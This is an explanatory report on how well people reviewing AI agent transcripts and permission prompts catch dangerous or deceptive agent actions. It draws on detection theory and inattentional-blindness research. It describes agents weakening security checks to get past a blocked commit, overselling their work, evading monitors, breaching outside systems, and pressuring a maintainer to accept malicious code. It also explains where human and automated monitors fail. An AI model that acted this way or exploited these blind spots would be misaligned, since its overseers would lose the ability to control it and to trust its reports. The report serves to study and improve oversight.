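# Why people reviewing AI agent transcripts miss misbehavior, and which review designs help

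## What transcript reviewers do and how their misses are counted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by making a plan, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next move. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers, analyse data and do AI research. Each run leaves a record, called a log, trajectory or transcript. People mostly read these records to find out whether the agent did its job, but some are also supposed to notice sabotage, deception or dangerous commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight that includes the ability to monitor for anomalies. Whether people do notice such problems is an empirical question, and psychologists were studying versions of it in radiologists and baggage screeners long before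 agent transcripts existed.

### Inside a transcript

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of an agent's run into inputs, a loop of steps, and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as the task instructions, the available tools and any system prompt. The loop may run for a handful of steps or for thousands. At each step, the model writes some text, often including visible reasoning, and usually calls a tool, such as a web search, a shell command or a file edit. The result or error message feeds into the next step. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, the grade it received. Most logs also include timestamps, token counts and error codes.

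In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in a company's invoicing program and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague must approve. The agent corrects the faulty function, adds a test and runs the whole test suite, which passes. At step 37 of 58, it tries to commit the change, but a security check blocks the commit because a file in one folder seems to contain a password. The agent's only reasoning at this point is that the file is probably test data and that excluding the folder will unblock the commit. It adds one line to the security check's settings to skip that folder from now on, and it never opens the file. The commit goes through. The closing summary accurately states that the agent fixed the rounding error, added a test and got a clean test run.

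The invoice run succeeded but contains an anomaly, which in this report means an action or statement that a reviewer should report even though the reviewer's main assignment does not call for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar case in which a real agent's deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skips verification.

A grade cannot reveal such a step. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that fail the same task, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the code. Both get the same pass/fail score. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a subtler case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging over each fly and then over the group. Instead,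 it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

Reviewing the procedure takes a while, though. The public dataset *SWE-chat* holds about 6,000 real coding sessions with 355,000 tool calls, or roughly 59 per session. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The raw log came to 7,230 words, and some runs are far longer.

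### Three jobs that go by the name of review

People read agent transcripts in at least three work settings, each with its own primary task, meaning the main thing the reviewer is there to judge.

Live approval happens while the agent is running. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause before a command and ask the user whether to proceed. The user is usually trying to finish a project, and the prompt interrupts that work with a security question. Mitchell and colleagues center their argument on this double role, in which the same person must pursue a goal through the agent and foresee what each of its steps might break. The steady run of prompts produces what researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions every day, and users approve 97% of the prompts.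 They are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude submits for approval.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. In the invoice run, the user would have seen a one-line edit to a settings file, somewhere between a test run and a commit. Live approval lets the user prevent harm by refusing an action before it happens, but the user sees only one action at a time and has to remember what led up to it.

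Reviewers read logs after the run is over. Their primary task is usually to decide whether the agent's work is correct, why it failed, or whether a test measured what it was meant to measure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair picture of the practice. Nobody can read every transcript in a large collection, so analysts sample: some runs that passed, some that failed, some that hit a limit, and some that finished suspiciously fast. They read a few transcripts in full. For others, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and the end to cover more ground, or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This is sensible advice for learning what a batch of runs looks like, but reviewers who followed it would nearly always miss the invoice agent's edit, because step 37 of 58 is not near the start or the end,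 and nothing marks it as a moment of interest until someone has noticed it.

In flag review, a person checks activity that an automated filter has flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how this works at AI companies that use agents for their own research. Separate AI models, called monitors, go through the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and choose a response. Assessing the anomaly is the reviewer's main task, and the reviewer knows that something was flagged and often where, so overlooking it is less of a worry. But the reviewer may still see a real case and dismiss it.

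There is at least one documented case of reviewers wrongly dismissing flags, though it involved training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, rather than transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts how automated monitors flagged flawed environments. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewing flagged transcripts involves the same human step.

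### Hits, misses and false alarms

Comparing reviewers, or ways of organising review, requires a few measures, which come from the psychology of detection.

The hit rate is the share of real anomalies that the reviewer reports, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the reviewer reports as anomalous. Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer can reach a hit rate of 100% by reporting every transcript.

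These rates depend on the reviewer's sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell anomalous cases from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they report. (In medicine, the same word means the hit rate.) The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before reporting. Suppose two people read the invoice transcript and neither reports it. One took the settings edit for ordinary housekeeping, while the other thought it odd, but not odd enough to report. Training or a clearer display might help the first reader, who has a sensitivity problem, while the second needs a lower criterion.

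Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that contain an anomaly. It is a property of the transcripts, but it affects how many of a reviewer's reports are correct. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain an anomaly, a reviewer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% catches about 17 of them and misses 3. The reviewer also wrongly reports about 157 of the 980 harmless transcripts, so fewer than one in ten of the roughly 174 reports is correct. The table shows results for the same reviewer, with the same two rates, at three different levels of prevalence.

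| Bad transcripts per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Wrongly reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 420 | 80 | 80 | 84% |
| 20 | about 17 | about 3 | about 157 | about 10% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 0 | about 160 | about 0.5% |

Under the standard model of detection, a reviewer with the same sensitivity could cut the false alarms from 157 to about 23 by using a stricter criterion for reporting. The hit rate would then be 50%, so the reviewer would miss 10 bad transcripts instead of 3. Overall accuracy would still rise, and it would be higher still for a reviewer who never reports anything, who would classify 98% of these transcripts correctly.

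How to balance misses against false alarms depends on how much work it takes to check a false alarm. Kirgis and colleagues argue that someone searching logs for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should concentrate on avoiding misses, because there will be few cases and it will be easy to sort the true from the false by hand. That seems right for deleted databases but less obviously right for the invoice run, where checking a report means opening the blocked file and finding out whether the password in it was real. Checking 157 reports of that sort is a lot of work.

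An automated filter raises the share of bad transcripts among those a person reviews, but the person can't catch the ones the filter misses. If a monitor had the same two rates as the reviewer above, it would flag about 174 transcripts, and nearly 10% of them would be bad, compared with 2% in the raw stream. The flagged transcripts would include 17 of the 20 bad ones, and a person who recognised 84% of those 17 would catch about 14.

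All of these calculations depend on knowing how many bad transcripts there were, which nobody knows in ordinary work. A false alarm is discovered when a colleague checks it, but a miss stays in the archive unnoticed. GovAI raises this problem with a figure from OpenAI, which reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees catch only the obvious cases, agreement with them shows very little. The solution is to plant cases whose answers are known. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors this way with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI wants companies to also publish the share of these attacks that reach human review and the share of those that the human reviewers escalate, which would be a hit rate for flag review.

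### How rare anomalies are

The figure of 20 in 1,000 is meant to be realistic. The best available indication of real prevalence is Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the research lab's own work. It measured two behaviors, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means the agent describes its work to the user more favorably than the evidence in the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, as the invoice agent did.

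Transluce wrote a detailed rubric for each behavior and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, apply it to all 8,600 sessions instead of having people read them. The model marked a case severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Staff revised the rubrics after trying them on 100 random runs, reading cases the model had marked severe, and comparing its verdicts with a small set labelled by hand. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

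The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, compared with 0.0% and 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions. Transluce's headline figure of "around 2%" therefore describes only the public sessions, and pooling the two sources would lower the rate for each behavior to about 1%. The public figure also depends heavily on who was sampled, because one user, whose projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. Some severe cases probably escaped detection, because the rubric-writers focused most on removing false alarms from the severe category and found lies of omission hard to catch. Two percent is reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate of severe misbehavior in that kind of coding work.

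Milder cases were much more common. Across all severity levels, the judge found monitor evasion in 14.7% of the public sessions and overselling in 34.7%. The invoice run would probably count as one of the milder cases, since a colleague still had to approve the pull request. Prevalence therefore depends a good deal on how severe a case must be before an organisation treats it as a reportable anomaly.

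Some events are so rare that no team of readers could search for them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan should have included, which it came across only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

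### Five ways to miss

Take a reviewer who has the invoice transcript open and does not report step 37. The research points to five separate causes.

- The reviewer is checking the rounding fix, and attention to that task keeps the settings edit from registering even though it is on the screen.
- The agent's explanation is fluent and sounds like something a competent engineer would write, so the reviewer reads the step and accepts it.
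- The last several hundred transcripts contained nothing worth reporting, and the reviewer has come to expect nothing and to demand more evidence.
- It is late in a long session, and detection has declined with time spent monitoring.
- The agent has been reliable for months, or an automated check has already cleared the run, and the reviewer looks less hard because of it.

Several of these causes can contribute to one miss, but they call for different remedies. A separate reading for anomalies alone addresses the competing task, but it leaves anomalies just as rare and adds reading time for people who may already be tired. Shorter shifts would help a tired reviewer but not one who finds the agent's explanation convincing. A second automated check might catch what the reviewer missed, but it might also lead the reviewer to rely on it and look less carefully.

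## How often people catch dangerous agent actions

The most direct evidence on how often people stop a dangerous agent action is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks proposed actions) does most of the approving that users used to do. The experiment tested whether this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. By Anthropic's count, the classifier was far safer, mostly because the people caught so few dangerous actions.

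### One dangerous prompt per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

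Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and let through 6 of the 143 that testers had blocked. The margin of error for the testers' rate is about two percentage points either way.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

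These numbers are startling, but they don't include how often the testers blocked harmless commands, which we need to know to judge how well they could tell safe commands from dangerous ones. If they also blocked 13.6% of harmless commands, they couldn't tell the two apart at all. If they blocked one harmless command in a thousand, then under the standard model of detection they were about as sensitive as the reviewer in the previous section who caught 84% of bad transcripts, but needed far more evidence before blocking a command. If they blocked 3%, the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts in ordinary work, their sensitivity would fall somewhere in between.

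Anthropic also had no comparison group of testers who knew a dangerous command was coming. Such a group would have shown how much of the 86% miss rate came from testers not reading the prompt and how much from them not knowing what the command would do.

Some testers may have read the command, understood it and approved it because nothing was at stake. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. Testers in a purpose-built environment with no real files could reasonably think the same way. On the other hand, the danger in the experiment was probably easier to spot than most. A command swapped in from outside may not fit the work around it, whereas a real agent's overreach usually looks like a sensible next step. The invoice agent's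 one-line settings edit, for example, would have been much harder to spot.

Fatigue may well explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared may also have been people who answer quickly and read little. For example, if half of all testers are careful and block 30% of dangerous commands, and the other half click fast and block 4%, the early hit rate is 17%. If only one in 25 of the testers who get past 50 prompts is careful, the late hit rate is 5%, even if no one tires during the session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random, and even random timing would not entirely fix this problem if slow readers reached the end of the session before their fiftieth prompt. Comparing early and late prompts among testers who worked at the same speed would help, but Anthropic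 has not published that comparison.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and a low human score helped its case for the new default, which is a good reason to want the missing details but little reason to doubt the count of 143. The comparison with the classifier needs more care. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an older Anthropic engineering post, gives both error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Some of those 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so at least some people were reading their prompts. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who manually approves every action carefully, and the 1,053 testers do not represent such users well.

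Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded the sessions for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions in either mode.

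### When people know that danger is the point

People catch a much larger share of dangerous actions in settings where they spend the whole session deciding what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and 7 that went further than the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

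The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They approved 94.1% of the required actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. So they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well, taking an average of about eight seconds per prompt.

The 59.6% figure depends a good deal on what counts as overreach. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The user had not requested this, but few people would consider it dangerous. Without that item, participants blocked about 68%. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

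People caught dangerous coding commands at a similar rate in a browser game. Players have one minute to approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands in the game, which its maker introduced in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* The follow-up, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed a third of the threats.

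About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the others caught every threat by blocking nearly everything. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time, presumably because it begins with the same letters as a command that wipes a disk.

Players missed some types of dangerous command much more often than others. They let through only 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that overstepped the agent's scope, such as reading stored passwords for cloud services. The most-missed command was `npm run analyze`, which 65% approved. It looks like a harmless analysis, but the agent's history, printed just above the prompt, showed that in this project the command would also send data to an outside server. Across three commands of this type, players missed 52%, compared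 with 28% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

This part of the game most resembles reading a transcript, because the evidence was on the screen but outside the line the player had to judge. Likewise, the blocked commit that explains the invoice agent's settings edit came one step before the edit.

| Study | What people judged | Share of items that were bad | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
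|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts during a coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | Every action of a simulated assistant | 39% | 59.6% | About 6% |
| scalex.dev | Commands in a one-minute game | About 34% | About 66% | Not reported overall |

Knowing what to look for probably explains some of the difference between 14% and 60% or more, but the studies also used different people and different actions, and danger was far more common in the two with high hit rates. A player who expects every third command to be a threat will read differently from a developer who has not seen one in months. The game's players also chose to play a game about spotting threats, and its maker warns that the frequency of threats and the time pressure were artificial. Still, the two studies show that people without special training can catch most overreach under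 favorable conditions, so 13.6% is not the limit of human ability.

### Why users reject plans but approve prompts

Anthropic found that people approved 97% of prompts in ordinary use but rejected 39% of plans. It takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans and click through prompts by habit. Nobody plants dangerous commands in ordinary use, so these figures don't measure how often people catch them.

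Part of the gap needs no such explanation. Users have many reasons to reject a plan that have nothing to do with danger, such as preferring another approach or wanting less done. They have little reason to reject a command that runs the test suite. Perfectly careful users would produce these same rejection rates if 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection.

Plans also cover what developers most want to control. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

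In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they supervise agents. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of the work. One looked at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between. For people who work this way, approving a permission prompt means repeating a decision they have already made. But agents also make new decisions as they work. The invoice agent decided to weaken the security check only after the check had blocked its commit, so no plan written beforehand would have mentioned it.

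The number of prompts is also a problem. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Of the 107 people who answered the study's questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are. In the same survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. That is hard to reconcile with testers approving a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, unless the two groups were very different or people who mean to be careful stop checking closely after a long run of harmless prompts.

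Being careful in general does not seem to help much either. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving actions without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might have both heard of more incidents and approved more actions. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

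Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. It is also higher than the 93% in Anthropic's older post. Agents may have improved since then, or users may have become less careful, but we can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

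In another part of Yan's experiment, participants who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreach they saw. These 35 people began by setting standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and the rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. They approved 67% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the screening was done. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, but it doesn't support the idea that showing fewer prompts is enough to make people review each one more carefully.

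### After the agent has acted

Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026. Users now have fewer actions to approve as they happen, which makes any checking they do afterwards more important.

In the one well-documented case of a person stopping a serious agent attack in the real world, that person was reviewing code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with the agents connected to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed the code was malicious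 and rejected it.

AISI's own staff learned of the problem from general security monitoring, which on 28 July flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Once alerted, they began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious submission. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The maintainer's catch is encouraging, but one success is weak evidence of how often people catch dangerous actions.

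Without an alarm, developers vary in how much of the record they read. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps when reviewing its work. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they log or audit agent actions. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely looked at action logs while an agent was running, and mostly skimmed them when they did. The surveys asked different questions, and "checking" a log can mean anything from glancing at it to reading it in full, which may explain much of the difference.

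Researchers also read transcripts, but usually to check whether an automatic detector is right. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 agent transcripts while seeing the detectors' labels, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in one step. In all 67, the author and the detector agreed on whether the final answer was correct. This procedure could not reveal what the author had missed, because the author had already seen the detector's verdict and the author's own verdict then served as the standard.

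Far fewer researchers have tested the human reviewers themselves. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov, Sun and colleagues gave annotators 32 whole transcripts. The annotators spent an average of 103 minutes on each and scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if one bad transcript and one harmless one were picked at random, the annotators would have rated the bad one as more suspicious about two times in three.

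A laboratory study of code produced by an agent is closer to checking finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

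Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. The rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions fared, though practice could explain some of the improvement. These were bugs in code, so the result would apply to misbehavior in a log only if people decide when to stop reading in much the same way for both. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have exposed few of the misses.

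## How a primary task hides what the reviewer is not looking for

Low hit rates like these have several causes, one of which psychologists can isolate in the laboratory. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible but unexpected while busy with another task. A reviewer absorbed in the rounding fix could miss the invoice agent's settings edit this way.

### The standard experiment

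Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who coined the term "inattentional blindness", briefly flashed a cross on a screen and asked people which arm was longer. After several ordinary trials, another shape appeared along with the cross, and the experimenter then asked whether the participant had noticed anything else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 25% and 75% of people miss the extra shape under typical conditions.

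Some experiments add two more trials. In the divided-attention trial, participants still judge the cross but now know that something extra may appear. In the full-attention trial, they only have to look for the extra object. If nearly everyone sees it then, the earlier misses can't be because it was too faint or too brief.

Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris tested the idea with video. Their participants counted the passes made by one of two basketball teams while a person in a gorilla suit, or in some versions a woman with an umbrella, walked through the game. Participants missed the intruder 46% of the time, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*.

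*Jurassic Mark* (Boger, Most and Franconeri, 2021) describes an eye-tracking study in which people who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as people who saw it. If the same holds for text, a record showing that a reviewer scrolled past step 37, or even paused there, is poor evidence that the reviewer took it in.

### Attention follows the features of the task

What people notice depends heavily on what they are tracking. Steven Most and colleagues had people count how often black shapes bounced off the edges of a screen while ignoring white shapes, or the reverse. People were much more likely to notice an unexpected shape in the color they were tracking than one in the color they were ignoring, and they noticed gray shapes at a rate in between. Psychologists call this tuning of attention to certain features an attentional set.

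The effect was large in a similar experiment by Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. 29% of people missed an unexpected shape in the color they were tracking, and 87% missed one in the color they were ignoring. Being conspicuous helps less than one would expect. In one of Most's experiments, almost 30% of participants missed a red cross that moved across a display of black and white shapes for five seconds. Fast motion does seem to help. The Association of American Universities reported that Pascal Wallisch and colleagues found that people absorbed in a task often notice unexpected objects that move quickly, but not slow ones. Transcripts have no such motion unless someone designs the viewer to add it.

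A reviewer grading the invoice fix is also tracking a particular set of things, presumably the faulty function, the new test and the test results. If the agent had tampered with the test, that would have been part of the set. The settings edit seems more like the surrounding clutter. Extending the finding from color to meaning is a real stretch, although there is some evidence that meaning matters. Mack and Rock found that people noticed an unexpected smiling face more often than a scrambled one of similar size.

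The difficulty of the task also matters. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 noticed the swab at the edge, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture in the middle.

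Tools that help with the primary task can make people more likely to miss other things. In another of these experiments, surgeons steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a dangerously placed optic nerve. An augmented display that outlined the anatomy made their steering more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 surgeons using it noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 using an ordinary display. The groups were small, and a later experiment showed a weaker effect on noticing the screw and no gain in steering. Still, these results are a reason for caution about transcript viewers that highlight the steps relevant to the grade and collapse the rest.

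### Lung scans and scatterplots

Reviewers of agent logs are often skilled people working with material they know well, so experiments on professionals are more relevant than those on students watching basketball. The best known is by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last set, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

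A later experiment by Williams and colleagues used real disease instead of a gorilla, which radiologists are arguably right to ignore because it is not a medical finding. Fifty radiologists searched for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where someone searching for lung nodules has little reason to look.

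Such misses also happen in hospitals, although the cause is harder to establish there. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical center. In 42% of them, the radiologist had not reported a visible abnormality. A further 7% involved visible abnormalities outside the area of interest, and in 22% the radiologist had found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. A transcript reviewer could easily stop early too. Once they find that the rounding fix is wrong, they know the run has failed and have no obvious reason to read on to step 37.

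Brady also warns about hindsight. An abnormality that a competent radiologist missed can look so obvious once someone points it out that a jury can't believe the radiologist was careful. Anyone investigating why a reviewer passed a bad transcript will already know that it contains misbehavior, which can make the misbehavior look just as obvious.

Boger and colleagues tested the effect with data charts, which are a little closer to log analysis. Participants saw scatterplots in quick succession and judged which way a set of blue X's sloped, ignoring blue and green circles. In two of the plots, the green circles formed a dinosaur. A comparison group saw the same plots at the same speed but was told only to watch for "anything unusual".

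| Time per plot | Missed the dinosaur while judging slopes | Missed it while watching for anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 of 15 | 5 of 20 |
| 2.5 seconds | 11 of 18 | 2 of 19 |

The researchers also asked everyone whether they had seen a gorilla, although there wasn't one. Some people said they had, including 5 of the 17 in the slower comparison group who reported the dinosaur. If we count everyone who reported a gorilla as having missed the dinosaur, the share who saw the dinosaur at the slower speed falls from 39% to 28% among those judging slopes and from 89% to 63% in the comparison group, which leaves a smaller but still wide gap.

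Boger and colleagues attribute the gap to the filtering that the slope task required. But the comparison group was also told to look for oddities, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the task hurt detection and how much the instruction helped. The dinosaur was also a shape, which people can recognise at a glance. Boger and colleagues suggest that future experiments hide an oddity of meaning instead, such as data in which a child is older than its parent. Nearly all anomalies in transcripts are of that type. Kates, Perche and colleagues may have come closest to such a test in *Don't blink* (2021), where they planted out-of-place text in written radiology reports.

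### When a miss counts as inattentional blindness

Not every failure to see something obvious is inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues require three things of a study before they accept that it tested for it:

- The object or event must be entirely unexpected. Once a participant has spotted one oddity, any later ones no longer count.
- The participant must be able to complete the primary task without detecting it.
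- The researchers must measure noticing directly, either by asking or by recording an action that clearly reveals it. Knowing where someone's eyes landed is not enough.

They applied these conditions to 14 medical papers and found at least one problem with each. The lung-scan study did comparatively well, since their only complaint was that it did not specify which answers counted as noticing. The most common problem was that researchers had included several unexpected objects, so anyone who found the first had a reason to look for more.

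One large survey did not meet the second condition. In it, 699 anesthesiologists and residents worked through five patient cases, the last of which included a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart. Only 34 reported it. But the instructions asked them to highlight remarkable findings, so noticing oddities was part of the job, and by the strict definition this was not inattentional blindness. The result gives little reason to expect that adding "and report anything unusual" to a reviewer's instructions would solve the problem. However, the researchers counted only what people wrote when invited to comment at the end, so some participants may have seen the gorilla and not bothered to mention it.

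By these conditions, a reviewer whose only job is to grade an agent's work can be inattentionally blind to sabotage if the sabotage leaves the graded work intact. A reviewer told to watch for sabotage while grading has a divided-attention task, and one looking only for sabotage has a search task, usually for something rare. People also miss things when dividing their attention or searching, and the boundary between these failures and inattentional blindness is not perfectly sharp. Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* that people can miss even a conspicuous thing they are searching for if it appears in an unexpected setting.

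None of the experiments on dangerous agent actions in the previous section cleanly tests inattentional blindness. Anthropic's testers did not know that a dangerous command was coming, but they had to judge that command to answer the permission prompt, and an approval doesn't show whether they had noticed the danger. Players of scalex.dev's game knew that they were looking for threats. Dissanayake and colleagues had told participants that the agent's code might be wrong, and they report that some of those who missed a defect had seen evidence of it but misinterpreted it, so these participants had at least noticed the evidence.

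Many working reviewers probably fall between these cases. Their guidelines may list sabotage among the things to report, much as hospitals expect radiologists to mention problems they happen to notice. Hults and colleagues think that misses under divided attention may well be the more common type in medicine, and the same seems likely for reviewers with such guidelines. A contractor who is paid to score whether agents completed their tasks and has never heard of an agent sabotaging anything is much closer to the people counting basketball passes.

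Automated graders may have the same problem. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report.

Inattentional blindness is also hard to measure inside an organisation because the event must be unexpected. Each reviewer gives only one usable result, since asking whether they noticed the event puts them on the lookout in later tests. If a company tested 20 reviewers and 10 missed the planted event, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and the company could not narrow that range by retesting the same people.

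### Experts and naturally observant people

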